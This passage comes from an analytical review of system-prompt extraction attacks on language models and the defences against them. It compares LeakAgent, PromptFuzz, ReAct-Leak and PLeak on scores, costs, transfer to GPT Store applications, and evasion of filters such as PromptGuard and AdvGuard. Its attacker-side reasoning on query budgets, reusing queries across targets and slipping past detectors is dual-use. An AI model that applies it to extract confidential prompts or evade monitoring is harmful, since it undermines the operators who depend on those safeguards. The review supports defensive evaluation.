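ReAct-Leak's average is higher than PromptFuzz's, but only because of Llama 3.1 8B. Without this model, PromptFuzz would lead 0.61 to 0.58 on WES. PromptFuzz beat ReAct-Leak on four of the six models by WES and on three by ROUGE, so the table is not a good reason to prefer either approach.

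On Llama 3.1 8B, PromptFuzz scored less than half as high as the handwritten queries, even though it was the best method on the larger model from the same family. A fuzzer that starts with decent seeds shouldn't end up so far below a handwritten list, because it can always keep a seed that works. The seeds, which the paper doesn't list, may have been poor for this model, or the search may have gone badly. Repeating the search a few times would have shown whether the low score was bad luck.

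PromptFuzz may also have been a poor fit for the task. Nie and colleagues report that, in early trials, the mutators of existing fuzzers, including PromptFuzz, didn't produce good extraction queries. But PromptFuzz beat the handwritten queries on five of the six models, so its mutators must have been of some use.

The query limit could also matter, but the paper doesn't give it for system prompt extraction. For training-data extraction, the limit was 20,000 queries. If the same limit applied here, a fuzzer that tried every mutant on all 88 prompts could test only 227 mutants. PromptFuzz's published budget allowed several times as many. Giving every method the same limit is fair in one sense, but a low limit favours methods that learn from few queries.

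ReAct-Leak could also do better than its score on Llama 3.1 8B suggests. When Nie and colleagues took the queries it had found on GPT-4o and ran them on this model, the similarity score was 30.5% higher than on GPT-4o. That would put it at about 0.78, above the 0.718 that LeakAgent reached after training directly on Llama 3.1 8B.

### Training and judging by the same score

LeakAgent has an advantage on WES because that score makes up 90% of its training reward. The rest of the reward favours responses of about the same length as the system prompt. ROUGE is a fairer measure because none of the methods was trained on it.

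On ROUGE, LeakAgent's average lead shrinks slightly, from 0.11 to 0.10 over ReAct-Leak and from 0.16 to 0.13 over PromptFuzz. The change varies by model. The lead over PromptFuzz halves on Mistral 7B, from 0.146 to 0.073, but grows on GPT-4o, from 0.090 to 0.155. Training on WES may have helped LeakAgent somewhat, but it doesn't explain most of the lead.

WES also exaggerates some differences. It counts the word edits needed to turn the response into the system prompt, then passes the result through an S-shaped curve, which Nie and colleagues made steep to bring out small differences. As printed, their formula would give a response with one wrong word a score of about 0.05, which can't be right because near-copies in the paper score almost 1. Dividing the number of edits by the length of the prompt before applying the curve gives plausible values for their examples.

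| Share of words that need editing | Approximate WES on this reading |
|---|---|
| One third | 0.92 |
| Half | 0.61 |
| Two thirds | 0.27 |

On this reading, a response can have a third of its words wrong and still score above 0.9. When between one third and two thirds of the words are wrong, a modest change in the text changes the score a lot. So a lead of 0.15 on WES could reflect a much smaller difference in how much of the prompt an attacker recovers.

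### Does the lead come from reinforcement learning?

Nie and colleagues conclude that their results confirm the advantage of reinforcement learning over fuzzing and over prompting a larger model. The test does not fully support this conclusion, because the three systems differ in much more than their search method. LeakAgent uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write its queries, ReAct-Leak uses GPT-4o, and the published version of PromptFuzz rewrites its seeds with GPT-3.5.

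LeakAgent also has features that other attacks could use. During training, it gives a bonus to queries that differ from earlier successes, which helps it produce five varied queries instead of five versions of the same one. Variety is particularly useful in this test because it gives the attacker more ways to get one good response.

When Nie and colleagues removed the bonus, LeakAgent's average similarity on Llama 3.1 8B fell by 10%. If that is a relative drop, the score would fall from 0.718 to about 0.65, and roughly 70% of the lead over ReAct-Leak would disappear. If it is a drop of ten percentage points, almost none of the lead would remain. A refiner could also be told to produce varied queries, but the test doesn't include one, so it can't separate the benefit of changing the attack model's weights from the benefit of variety.

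On most of the targets, a small open model trained for the task wrote better extraction queries than GPT-4o did through refinement. An attacker who is willing to train a model therefore doesn't need the most capable one.

### Why did PLeak collapse?

PLeak scored between 0.08 and 0.14 on the three open models, far below even the handwritten queries. This is surprising because PLeak could use each target's gradients, and Hui and colleagues had reported that it recovered most prompts exactly in their original tests. Nie and colleagues attribute the difference from those earlier results to the newer and larger models they tested.

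A later test makes that explanation doubtful. As a baseline for their own defence, Nayan and colleagues ran PLeak and LeakAgent on four undefended open models, with secret prompts from the same public collection that Nie and colleagues had used.

| Target model | Exact match: PLeak | Exact match: LeakAgent | ROUGE-L: PLeak | ROUGE-L: LeakAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 73% | 89% | 0.95 | 0.93 |
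| Falcon 3 | 73% | 84% | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.2 | 92% | 89% | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 95% | 95% | 0.97 | 0.94 |

PLeak extracted 92% of Llama 3.2's system prompts exactly. Llama 3.2 is newer than any model in the earlier comparison, so the target's age can't be the whole explanation. LeakAgent still had more exact matches on average, but PLeak scored slightly higher on ROUGE-L.

The set-up of the earlier test probably hurt PLeak. PLeak tries many replacement tokens at every step, so a query limit that counted those trials could have stopped its search early. PLeak's method also treats the system prompt and the query as one continuous text, but chat models usually receive markers between the two, so a query tuned without the markers might fail when they are present. Neither paper tests these explanations.

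The scoring method is a less likely cause. PLeak normally compares the replies to several queries and keeps the text they share, while Nie and colleagues scored each response separately. Scoring them separately would leave some extra text in the result, but WES is based on the best-matching passage, so it shouldn't drop to 0.1 if the response contains the prompt.

*Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (2025) also found PLeak ineffective, with similarity scores below 0.25 on commercial coding agents. In that study, however, the queries had to transfer to unfamiliar products, while Nie and colleagues optimised theirs on the target model itself, which should have been much easier.

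Nayan and colleagues ran each attack with its default settings, reported no common query limit, and left PromptFuzz and ReAct-Leak out of this part of their study. LeakAgent's ROUGE scores were also far higher than in its original paper, so their set-up may have been easier for any attack. Their test supports the claim that LeakAgent works when other researchers run it, but it doesn't support the very large gap between LeakAgent and PLeak.

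### The same number of hours, but different bills

Nie and colleagues report that every black-box method took four to six hours to train and test. Time is therefore little reason to choose one search method over another, although the handwritten queries need no search.

The methods use those hours differently. LeakAgent needs a graphics card to train its attack model. To save memory, it stores the model's weights at lower precision and trains only a small set of additional weights. Once the card is available, each additional query costs very little to write because it is only 15 to 64 tokens long. Nie and colleagues don't say which card they used, so their hours can't be converted into a rental price.

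ReAct-Leak needs no graphics card if the target is a closed model, but the attacker pays for GPT-4o. Each round costs more than the last if GPT-4o's input includes the record of earlier attempts. An attacker using PromptFuzz also pays for a model to write the queries, but that model is GPT-3.5, chosen partly because it was cheap.

None of this counts towards the shared limit, which covers only queries to the target, so two methods that use the same number of queries can cost very different amounts.

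### Spreading the search over many targets

The cost of an offline search also depends on how often the attacker can reuse its results. If a search takes *S* queries, the attacker uses its results on *n* applications, and each application then receives *r* queries, the average cost is

$$\text{queries per application} = \frac{S}{n} + r.$$

In the test by Nie and colleagues, *r* was 50 because they ran each of the five queries ten times. Their paper doesn't give *S*, so the example below uses PromptFuzz's published budget of 150,000 queries.

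| Applications attacked | Search queries per application | Queries sent to each application | Total per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,000 | 50 | 150,050 |
| 1,000 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| 5,000 | 30 | 50 | 80 |

Almost all the queries go to the search when there is only one application. With 1,000 applications, the total falls to 200 queries per application, and further reuse cannot bring it below 50.

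For a live search, the cost per application stays roughly constant. If it takes *L* queries, the offline method becomes cheaper once

$$n > \frac{S}{L - r}.$$

If a live attack takes 80 queries per application, the illustrative figure used earlier for ExtraHerO, the offline search uses fewer queries in total only beyond 5,000 applications. The earlier threshold of 1,875 was too low because it left out the 50 queries that the attacker still has to send to each application. If a live attack took 200 queries, the threshold would be 1,000.

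If the live search needs 50 queries or fewer, the offline method never matches it on total queries. JustAsk averages about five turns on closed models, well below 50, but that average excludes the consistency checks, and many of the extractions were vague.

The attacker could lower *r* by sending each of the five queries once. The scores in the main table would no longer apply, because they depend on choosing the best of repeated responses.

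Reusing queries across targets can work well. Yu and colleagues used PromptFuzz's best queries in the Tensor Trust competition, where each player's defence is a separate target, and reached seventh place among more than 4,000 accounts within two hours.

The formula assumes that one search is enough for every application, which is optimistic. Nie and colleagues searched separately on each of their six models. An attacker who did the same and used the results on 1,000 applications would need 950 queries per application, 900 for the searches and 50 for the replays. Failed training runs add to this. If one LeakAgent run in four failed, for example, each successful search would take an average of 200,000 queries.

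Handwritten queries are a useful baseline. Testing all 11 once on the 88 known prompts takes 968 queries, so choosing the best five and trying them on one application takes 1,018. A search of 150,000 queries uses nearly 150 times as many. With that search, LeakAgent raised the average WES from 0.50 to 0.70. An attacker interested in a single application would do better to try the handwritten queries first and search only if they fail.

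### What this costs in money

At PromptFuzz's 2024 rate of about $30 for 150,000 queries, attacking one application costs $30, while attacking 1,000 costs about four cents per application. These prices are out of date and exclude the cost of LeakAgent's hardware and ReAct-Leak's use of GPT-4o.

Longer system prompts also raise the price, because the model processes the prompt with every query. The longest commercial prompts that Li and colleagues collected are about 40 times as long as their simplest ones. A search on the longest prompts could easily cost hundreds of dollars more, even at the old prices.

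The operator usually pays for the model when an attacker queries the real application, so a live search can be cheap for the attacker even when it uses more queries in total.

### No equal-budget test on newer models

No published test appears to compare all three approaches under one query limit on models from 2025 or 2026. The rerun by Nayan and colleagues comes closest, but it includes only one of the three approaches, and its newest target models date from late 2024.

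Among other recent comparisons, the ExtraHerO experiments used GPT-4o, another 2024 model, and included none of the three methods. *JustAsk* covers much newer models but doesn't test any of the three on them.

*Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* suggests that the ranking could change on newer products. Its attack, ToolLeak, reached a similarity of 0.949 on the coding tool Cursor, compared with 0.665 for the best combination of simpler attacks. ToolLeak exploits the way coding agents call tools, and the chatbots in the six-model comparison didn't call any. For such agents, finding a different way to get at the system prompt may matter more than searching harder for the right wording.

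## Transfer to other models and to deployed applications

An offline search is worthwhile only if the queries it produces also work on applications that the attacker didn't practise on. The six-model comparison tested each method on new system prompts of a similar form, but always on the same model that the method had used for its search.

An attacker who knows which model an application uses can often search for attack queries on that model through its developer's API. However, the application's owner may not disclose the model, and can replace it at any time. If the attacker's queries don't transfer well to the new model, the attacker would have to repeat the search, which for PromptFuzz could mean another 150,000 queries.

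### Replaying queries on other models

Nie and colleagues took the five best queries that each method had found on one model, ran them on the other five models without further search, and scored the results with WES. With six models, this gives 30 pairs of source and target for each method. They left out the handwritten queries, which have no source model, and PLeak, which had done badly even on the models it was optimised for.

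Most reported scores fell after transfer. Among the model pairs where the score fell, the average drop was 30.5% for LeakAgent, 38% for ReAct-Leak and 39.4% for PromptFuzz. Drops could be especially large from an open model to a closed one. From Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, scores fell by 37.7% on average across the three methods and by 26.4% for LeakAgent. From Llama 3.1 8B to Claude 3 Haiku, the average drop was 28.7%, but LeakAgent's was only 5.6%. From closed models to open ones, scores fell by 14.1% on average, and some rose.

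These percentages compare a query's score on the target with its score on the source. An attacker cares more about the score on the target, and whether a method that uses fewer resources would have matched it. The table gives estimated target scores for the replayed queries, calculated by applying the reported changes to the WES results from the main comparison.

| Queries | Target | Estimated score after replay | Same method, searching on the target | Handwritten queries on the target |
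|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeakAgent, from Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.745 | 0.471 |
| LeakAgent, from Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.68 | 0.530 | 0.489 |
| ReAct-Leak, from GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.78 | 0.615 | 0.569 |
| ReAct-Leak, from GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.744 | 0.706 |

Queries that LeakAgent learned on another model beat the handwritten ones by about 0.06 when replayed on GPT-4o. Training on GPT-4o itself gave a lead of 0.27, so roughly four fifths of the benefit was lost in transfer.

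In the second and third rows, the replayed queries outperformed those the same method found by searching on the target. This is unexpected, because searching on the target should be an advantage. The searches on the target may have found weak queries, which would fit LeakAgent's sensitivity to its random seed. An attacker could guard against a poor search by searching on several models and keeping the queries that work best on known prompts.

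The estimates assume that each percentage is relative to the source score, which is how Nie and colleagues describe the gains. If the percentages were relative to the score from searching on the target, ReAct-Leak would have scored 0.91 on the larger Llama, well above every score in the main comparison.

### An average that leaves out the gains

The overall averages cover only the pairs where the score fell, which can make a method look worse than it is. For example, if one method's scores fall by 40% on five pairs and rise on the other 25, while another's fall by 30% on all 30, the first method transfers far better but has the larger average fall.

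PromptFuzz had at least one gain of this kind. The queries it found on Llama 3.1 8B scored higher on Mistral 7B, which isn't surprising because they had scored only 0.252 on Llama. The average excludes that gain, and each method's average can cover a different set of pairs, so the three figures don't establish which method transfers best overall.

LeakAgent's smaller falls in score are still an advantage, because it usually started from higher scores. Applying each method's average fall to its average WES in the main comparison gives about 0.49 for LeakAgent, 0.37 for ReAct-Leak and 0.33 for PromptFuzz. The handwritten queries averaged 0.50 without any search. These estimates may be a little low, since a method's score is more likely to fall when it starts from one of its best. Even so, when queries transfer badly, an attacker may do just as well with handwritten ones.

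### Do better-aligned models produce better queries?

Nie and colleagues attribute the difference between the two directions of transfer to safety alignment, the training that teaches a model to refuse certain requests. They argue that queries found on a strongly aligned model keep more of their effect on a weakly aligned one than queries transferred in the opposite direction. On this view, it is harder to find queries that work on closed models, and a query that does should also work on easier targets.

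However, the test can't separate better queries from easier targets. The handwritten queries, which nobody had tuned for any of the six models, averaged 0.57 on the three open models and 0.42 on the three closed ones, so they appear to lose about a quarter of their score from open to closed models and gain about a third in the other direction. Compared with that gain, an average loss of 14.1% from closed to open models is quite poor, unless this average also leaves out the gains.

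Training against a more resistant target model can also make learning more difficult. An attack model that gets almost nothing but refusals receives little useful reward, and Nie and colleagues warn that training can then become a random search. This might explain why LeakAgent did so poorly when it trained on Claude 3 Haiku.

A fairer test would replay queries from different sources on the same target. Sun and Karafili did this with jailbreaks from their evolutionary search, and those found on a better-aligned model were more likely to avoid a refusal from newer OpenAI models. This supports the training-ground explanation, but the comparison is also biased because they replayed only queries that had worked on the source model. Those queries covered all of the harmful goals for the less aligned source, but less than a third for the better-aligned one. The goals in that smaller set were probably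 easier, which would have helped the better-aligned source's queries on the new models too.

Shared training data may also affect transfer. *ThinkTrap* (2025) studies queries that make a model produce extremely long answers. Queries found offline on one 8-billion-parameter model transferred poorly to other models, even within the same family, but transferred well to models fine-tuned on the same dataset. An attack developed on a model from the target's family could therefore still transfer poorly.

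People who write attacks by hand also produce both general and highly specific ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to hide malicious instructions in the emails, files and web pages that agents read. Some strategies worked on several model families and in 21 of the 41 test scenarios. The organisers also released 95 attacks that had succeeded against the open model Qwen but didn't work on any closed model. They caution that participants could adapt a successful strategy from one model to another, which may make transfer look easier than it is. A fixed query from an offline search isn't adapted in this way.

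### Twelve applications in the GPT Store

Nie and colleagues also tried their queries on 12 popular applications in OpenAI's GPT Store. The applications' system prompts were unknown, so no method could search on them. PLeak used queries from Llama 3.1 8B, while the three black-box search methods used queries from GPT-4o. The table shows the results of the first run, before the researchers added a guardrail.

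| Method | Applications judged to have leaked |
|---|---|
| PLeak | 2 of 12 |
| Handwritten queries | 9 of 12 |
| PromptFuzz | 10 of 12 |
| ReAct-Leak | 11 of 12 |
| LeakAgent | 12 of 12 |

If the applications ran on GPT-4o, as seems likely, the black-box methods only had to transfer to new system prompts. PLeak also had to transfer to a new model, so its low score isn't comparable with theirs. PLeak had done much better when its developers tested it on Poe.

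Each method ranked above the handwritten queries beat the one below it by a single application. Even the gap between the handwritten queries and LeakAgent is weak evidence that LeakAgent is better. They differed on three applications, all in LeakAgent's favour. If the two were equally good and each difference were equally likely to favour either one, LeakAgent would win all three one time in eight.

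The judges checked only for relevance to the application, so some of these leaks could be invented. One published extraction, from a design tool, looks more convincing. The extracted text tells the model to shorten each user's request to 120 characters and not to ask about colours or fonts. A model is less likely to invent such specific rules than a general description of a design assistant. But the model introduced the text as an edited version of its system prompt, so it probably isn't an exact copy. The count of 12 doesn't distinguish between exact copies, edited versions and vague descriptions.

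### PromptFuzz in a live game and on 20 applications

In May 2024, Yu and colleagues tested PromptFuzz's queries against live opponents in the Tensor Trust game. They used the five best queries for extracting access codes and the five best for output hijacking, and wrote no new ones by hand. They broke into the accounts ranked fifth, sixth, eighth and tenth, but not the top four or the ninth, and reached seventh place among more than 4,000 accounts.

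This result is good evidence that the queries worked on defences outside the benchmark. It is weaker evidence of transfer between models, because the benchmark's defences came from the same game and the search had used the model that the game ran on when players wrote those defences. The rank also depends on how much a player has stolen, so a few successes against rich accounts can raise it a lot. Half of the queries were designed for output hijacking, so the result doesn't show how often the team extracted a secret.

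The leaderboard listed the team's account with an attack success rate of 14.1%. If this is the share of the team's attempts that worked, it is far below the 64.9% that PromptFuzz's best extraction query achieved in the benchmark. Some of the gap would be expected, since the team used ten queries and attacked some of the strongest players.

The team then tested real applications, which involved a different task as well as new system prompts. They manually submitted their six reworded extraction queries to the ten most popular applications in both the GPT Store and Coze. The best query worked on nine of the GPT Store applications but only four of the Coze applications, or 65% overall. Sending all six queries to each application would have worked at least as often.

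Yu and colleagues plausibly suggest that the Coze applications may have had better defences, but those defences may have worked mainly against this small set of queries. In the later survey of 1,200 applications, which covered both stores and used many public queries, at least 81% of the applications on each platform leaked their system prompts.

### Live search depends less on transfer

A live search can adapt when its first query fails, so it doesn't need wording that is known in advance to work on an unfamiliar model. Zheng and colleagues criticise LeakAgent for learning from fewer than 90 harmless prompts without accounting for defensive instructions. JustAsk avoids this problem because it responds to the real target, and it needs no retraining for each new model.

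Live search still relies on earlier experience. JustAsk can't add to its 28 strategies, so if none suits a new model, rewording them may not be enough. ExtraHerO similarly depends on its template. These systems need a general approach to transfer, which is probably more durable than the exact wording of a query.

An attacker could combine offline and live search by trying prepared queries first and adapting only when they fail. On the 12 GPT Store applications, an attacker who began with the handwritten list would have needed to adapt on only three.

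## Defences and how they fare against each approach

A query that transfers well to a new application may still fail if the developer has defended that application. The developer can add instructions to the system prompt or filter incoming messages. Whoever controls the model can also train it to refuse, check its replies for leaks, or replace the readable prompt with something the model can't copy.

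### Instructions in the system prompt

The simplest defence is a sentence that tells the model to keep its instructions private. About half of the leaking applications in the 1,200-application survey included such a sentence. Zheng and colleagues tested this defence on newer models. They gave known system prompts to Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, then attacked each model with JustAsk. The extracted text had an average embedding similarity to the true prompt of 0.719 with no defence and 0.676 with a simple ban on disclosure. A longer, attack-aware instruction, which listed JustAsk's techniques and explained how to recognise and answer them, lowered the average to 0.587. For Claude, the simple ban raised the similarity slightly, from 0.600 to 0.616.

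The planted prompts resembled the models' usual descriptions of themselves, so a reply that leaked nothing could still score well above zero. A similarity of 0.587 therefore doesn't mean that the attacker recovered 59% of the text. If a reply that leaked nothing scored 0.5, the attack-aware instruction would have removed about 60% of what the attack gained. The scores also vary between experiments. In the test of JustAsk's consistency check, which also used planted prompts, Claude's extraction reached 0.87 without a defence. The gap between that and 0.600 is nearly three times the effect of the attack-aware instruction on Claude.

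The attack-aware instruction also had an advantage because it described the attack it was tested against. It might be much less effective against queries from a fuzzer or from LeakAgent, which don't use JustAsk's list of strategies.

Nayan and colleagues tested the sandwich defence, which places protective instructions before and after the user's message. Across four open models, it reduced LeakAgent's average exact-match rate from 89% to 63% and PLeak's from 83% to 56%. On Qwen 2.5, however, LeakAgent still extracted 93% of prompts exactly, compared with 95% without the defence.

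### Filters that judge one message at a time

PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, checks each incoming message for signs of prompt injection or jailbreaking. Nie and colleagues placed it in front of the 12 GPT Store applications and, in a separate test, in front of Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o. Nayan and colleagues later measured the recall (the share of attack queries caught) of its successor, Prompt Guard 2. In the table, arrows show the change from adding the filter, and similarity is WES.

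| Attack | Store applications that leaked | Similarity, Llama 3.1 8B | Similarity, GPT-4o | Recall of Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten queries | 9 → 0 | Not reported | Not reported | 95–97% |
| PromptFuzz | 10 → 0 | 0.252 → 0.000 | 0.655 → 0.408 | 91–95% |
| ReAct-Leak | 11 → 0 | 0.615 → 0.000 | 0.599 → 0.000 | Not tested |
| LeakAgent | 12 → 12 | 0.718 → 0.589 | 0.745 → 0.745 | 35% |
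| PLeak | 2 → 2 | 0.084 → 0.084 | Not applicable | 57% |

Two teams, using different versions of PromptGuard, thus found that it catches most handwritten and fuzzed queries but misses many of LeakAgent's. Nie and colleagues suspect that PromptGuard was trained on the well-known handwritten queries, and that the other methods didn't change them enough to evade detection. LeakAgent starts from a neutral instruction and learns its wording from the reward, so its queries may resemble the well-known ones less.

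The result for the store applications is less decisive than it seems. PromptGuard classifies only the message, and each method presumably sent the same queries to all 12 applications, so a query that got past the filter once would get past it every time. The difference between 12 leaks and none therefore depends on how the filter classified about five queries per method.

PromptFuzz's score of 0.408 on GPT-4o is puzzling, because the fuzzed queries that failed on all 12 store applications also came from GPT-4o. Nie and colleagues don't explain the difference. Most likely, one or two of the five queries got past the filter. The test keeps the best response for each system prompt, so one such query can produce a substantial score. If a filter catches 93% of fuzzed queries and its errors are independent, it has only a 70% chance of catching all five.

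That still doesn't explain why the same query leaked nothing from the store applications. It might have passed the filter there too but failed against the applications' prompts, the two tests might have used different queries, or the table might contain an error. Whatever the cause, the GPT-4o result means PromptGuard can't be relied on to stop fuzzing.

A stricter filter would catch more attacks but also block more legitimate users. Prompt Guard 2 wrongly flagged between 3% and 13% of harmless messages. These rates are rough, because the figure for one set of maths questions ranged from 4% to 11% depending on which attack the researchers had mixed in, even though other messages shouldn't affect a filter that judges each one separately.

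Other filters also miss many extraction queries. LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit, caught about 72% of LeakAgent's queries. Yang and colleagues found that DataSentinel, a prompt injection detector, caught only 38.3% of their extraction queries. They point out that injection detectors look for attempts to take over the application, while many extraction queries make no such attempt and look like ordinary requests.

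### Filters that follow a whole session

Nayan and colleagues designed AdvGuard to detect an attacker who keeps rewording a request. AdvGuard first scores each message separately with a classifier and blocks any with a risk score above 0.8. It then adds each remaining message to a graph of the user's session and links it to the most similar earlier message if the two are similar enough. The researchers set this similarity threshold using 10,000 harmless queries.

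Someone who asks about unrelated subjects produces mostly isolated points, whereas an attacker who repeatedly revises a query produces a growing group of linked points. AdvGuard gives each group *C* the score

$$s_C = \sum_{(i,j) \in C} w_{ij},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the similarity of two linked messages. Five messages joined by four links of 0.8 would score 3.2. Once a group contains 30 messages, a statistical test checks whether its score is unusually high.

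A person polishing an essay also sends many similar messages, so a high score can come from harmless use. AdvGuard therefore examines the shape of the group. Two groups with the same total score can have different shapes, such as a chain, where each message resembles the one before it, or a star, where they all resemble a single message. AdvGuard converts the group into a line graph, in which every link becomes a point and two points are connected if their links shared a message. A small neural network trained on harmless and malicious examples then classifies this graph. If the network classifies it as an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

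AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of attack queries in tests with four attacks and five kinds of harmless traffic, and it wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of harmless messages. It caught at least 94% of LeakAgent's queries. It also did well on types of attack it had not been trained on.

The researchers then put AdvGuard between two attacks and their targets, so an attack received a refusal whenever AdvGuard blocked its query. The table compares the results with those of other defences, averaged over GPT-2, Falcon 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5.

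| Defence | Exact match: PLeak | Exact match: LeakAgent | ROUGE-L: PLeak | ROUGE-L: LeakAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 89% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Sandwich | 56% | 63% | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Output filter | 5% | 10% | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Prompt obfuscation | 1% | 2% | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| PromptKeeper | 0% | Below 1% | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| AdvGuard | Below 1% | Below 1% | 0.22 | 0.25 |

AdvGuard kept exact matches at 0–1% on every model. PromptKeeper, which tests the model's replies, did about equally well, so AdvGuard's main advantage is that it needs only the incoming messages. The output filter, which deletes passages copied from the system prompt, stopped most exact matches, but its ROUGE-L scores suggest that much of the wording still leaked.

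AdvGuard's session graph is less useful against an attacker who sends only a few queries. LeakAgent and PromptFuzz normally search offline and can send five finished queries to the real application, far fewer than the 30 related messages that AdvGuard needs. Only the single-message classifier could stop them. It caught at least 95% of attack queries in one experiment but only 69% in another. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five queries gets through is 23% if it catches 95% of them and 84% if it catches 69%.

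The main recall figures don't show whether AdvGuard detects an attack before the prompt leaks, because each test session contained at least 900 attack queries. Missing the first 40 would reduce recall by only about four percentage points, but those 40 could be enough to extract the prompt. Nayan and colleagues also report 100% recall in some sessions, although AdvGuard's graph can't identify a group until 30 messages have gone through. They may have counted the first messages as detected once AdvGuard flagged the group.

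The test with the attacks in the loop has a similar limitation. LeakAgent had to learn while AdvGuard was blocking its queries, whereas a real attacker would train on an unprotected copy first. AdvGuard should do better against a fuzzer or a refiner that makes many attempts on the live application, but the study included neither ExtraHerO nor JustAsk. JustAsk averages only about five turns on closed models, so it might finish before AdvGuard's graph becomes useful. AdvGuard treats each session separately, so it can't connect an attack spread over several accounts. The researchers tested it against leakage only on fairly small open models.

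### Training the model to refuse

Nie and colleagues tested two defences that train a model to resist prompt injection. StruQ barely helped, reducing the similarity score for handwritten queries from 0.569 to 0.501. SecAlign, which trains the model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones, kept the score below 0.10 for all four attacks.

The researchers also made their own defence, LeakAgent-D, by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to refuse LeakAgent's queries. They then reran each attack's search on the hardened models.

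| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B, undefended | LeakAgent-D | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLeak | 0.084 | 0.127 | 0.080 |
| PromptFuzz | 0.252 | 0.063 | 0.079 |
| ReAct-Leak | 0.615 | 0.155 | 0.092 |
| LeakAgent | 0.718 | 0.063 | 0.085 |

Rerunning the searches makes this a harder test than replaying old queries. LeakAgent-D still resisted LeakAgent well, but ReAct-Leak scored more than twice as high as LeakAgent against it. Training on one attacker's queries may give less protection against an attacker whose queries differ. LeakAgent's low score may also be partly due to its search failing against a target that refuses almost everything.

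SecAlign considerably damaged the model's normal abilities. The model's accuracy at classifying sentiment as positive or negative fell from 85.5% to 54.3%, close to guessing, and its accuracy on maths problems fell from 11.6% to 4.0%. Its reading-comprehension score rose slightly, from 0.116 to 0.125. With LeakAgent-D, accuracy stayed at 90.5% on sentiment and rose from 34.3% to 37.7% on maths, but the reading-comprehension score fell from 0.513 to 0.459. The two defences started from different base models, so only the changes are comparable.

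Nie and colleagues published an example that shows a further problem with SecAlign. They told the model to act as a translator and gave it a greeting in French. The model repeated its instructions almost word for word instead of translating the greeting. The researchers present this as a failure to follow instructions, but in a real application it would also leak the prompt to a user who hadn't asked for it.

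### Checking replies and hiding the text

PromptKeeper uses the statistical likelihood of a reply to judge whether it leaks the system prompt. If the reply appears to leak it, PromptKeeper has the model answer again with a dummy prompt. Two other defences replace the prompt's text with vectors, so the original wording is no longer there to copy. PromptObfuscation converts the prompt into vectors that the model receives as input, while SysVec inserts a vector into one of the model's internal layers.

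Yang and colleagues compared these defences on LeakBench, a benchmark with 50 system prompts, 200 attack queries for each model and about 5,000 harmless queries. A language model rated the amount leaked and the quality of answers to the harmless queries on a scale of 1 to 10. Each cell below gives the leakage rating (lower is better), then the quality rating (higher is better).

| Defence | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
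|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive instruction only | 4.73 / 7.29 | 6.14 / 7.64 | 5.76 / 6.64 |
| PromptKeeper | 2.58 / 3.99 | 5.85 / 5.57 | 2.53 / 4.45 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.14 / 4.34 | 1.12 / 5.34 | Not applicable |
| SysVec | 1.08 / 3.98 | 1.11 / 4.36 | 1.95 / 4.13 |
| AREA | 1.57 / 6.53 | 1.40 / 7.13 | 2.06 / 6.27 |

PromptKeeper did much worse here than in the AdvGuard study. On Llama 3.1 8B it leaked almost as much as a defensive instruction alone. The attacks and scoring methods differed, so it isn't clear which result is more typical. LeakBench also found that PromptKeeper can make ordinary answers worse. The likelihood of harmless answers varies widely in open-ended applications, which can trigger false alarms, and the user then gets an answer generated without the application's instructions. The AdvGuard study didn't report how the rival defences affected ordinary answers.

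PromptObfuscation and SysVec leaked very little, but their answers were also poor. Both learn to imitate the original prompt from a limited set of examples, so they can lose rules that those examples don't cover.

### AREA and attention drift

AREA, the defence that Yang and colleagues developed, keeps the original prompt and tries to make the model pay more attention to its defensive instruction. It targets the pattern described earlier, in which successful attacks coincide with low attention to that instruction. The researchers call this attention drift and measure it with the ratio

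$$\text{DAR} = \frac{A_{\text{def}}}{A_{\text{def}} + A_{\text{adv}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{def}}$ is the output's average attention to each token of the defensive instruction, and $A_{\text{adv}}$ is the same average for the attack query. If these are 0.02 and 0.06, the ratio is 0.25.

The researchers followed the attention calculation step by step to find the source of the imbalance. The model's internal representations of the two texts hardly differed in size. A gap appeared in the scores for each token's relevance to the next word, and it widened when the softmax function turned these scores into attention. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a token that scores 1 point higher than another gets about 2.7 times as much attention.

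The average lead was much smaller, however. Among tokens with non-negative scores on Llama 3.1 8B, attack queries averaged 0.727 and defensive instructions 0.631, which would give the attack only about 10% more attention per token. A few tokens with unusually high scores probably account for much of the imbalance. The pattern also doesn't prove that attention drift causes leaks, since a model about to comply with a request might attend more to it for other reasons.

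AREA adds a soft prompt, a short series of trained vectors, directly after the defensive instruction. The model's own weights stay fixed. Training chooses the vectors *v* that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = \lambda_t \mathcal{L}_t(v) + \lambda_b \mathcal{L}_b(v) + \lambda_u \mathcal{L}_u(v).$$

The first term rewards attention to the defensive instruction at the start of the answer. The second rewards a fixed refusal to attack queries, and the third keeps answers to harmless queries close to those of the undefended model. The λ values weight the terms. Because the second term trains the refusal directly, AREA's success isn't clear evidence for the attention explanation.

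On LeakBench, AREA leaked slightly more than SysVec but gave much better answers. Training AREA took about nine minutes per system prompt on one H200 graphics card. LeakBench lists community collections, handwritten queries and PLeak as its attack sources, but not PromptFuzz or LeakAgent, so the scores mostly measure resistance to ready-made queries.

Yang and colleagues tested AREA against a language model that revised its queries over many rounds. When the attacker searched offline, AREA kept leakage well below the undefended level. In a live search, leakage rose slightly over time but remained fairly low.

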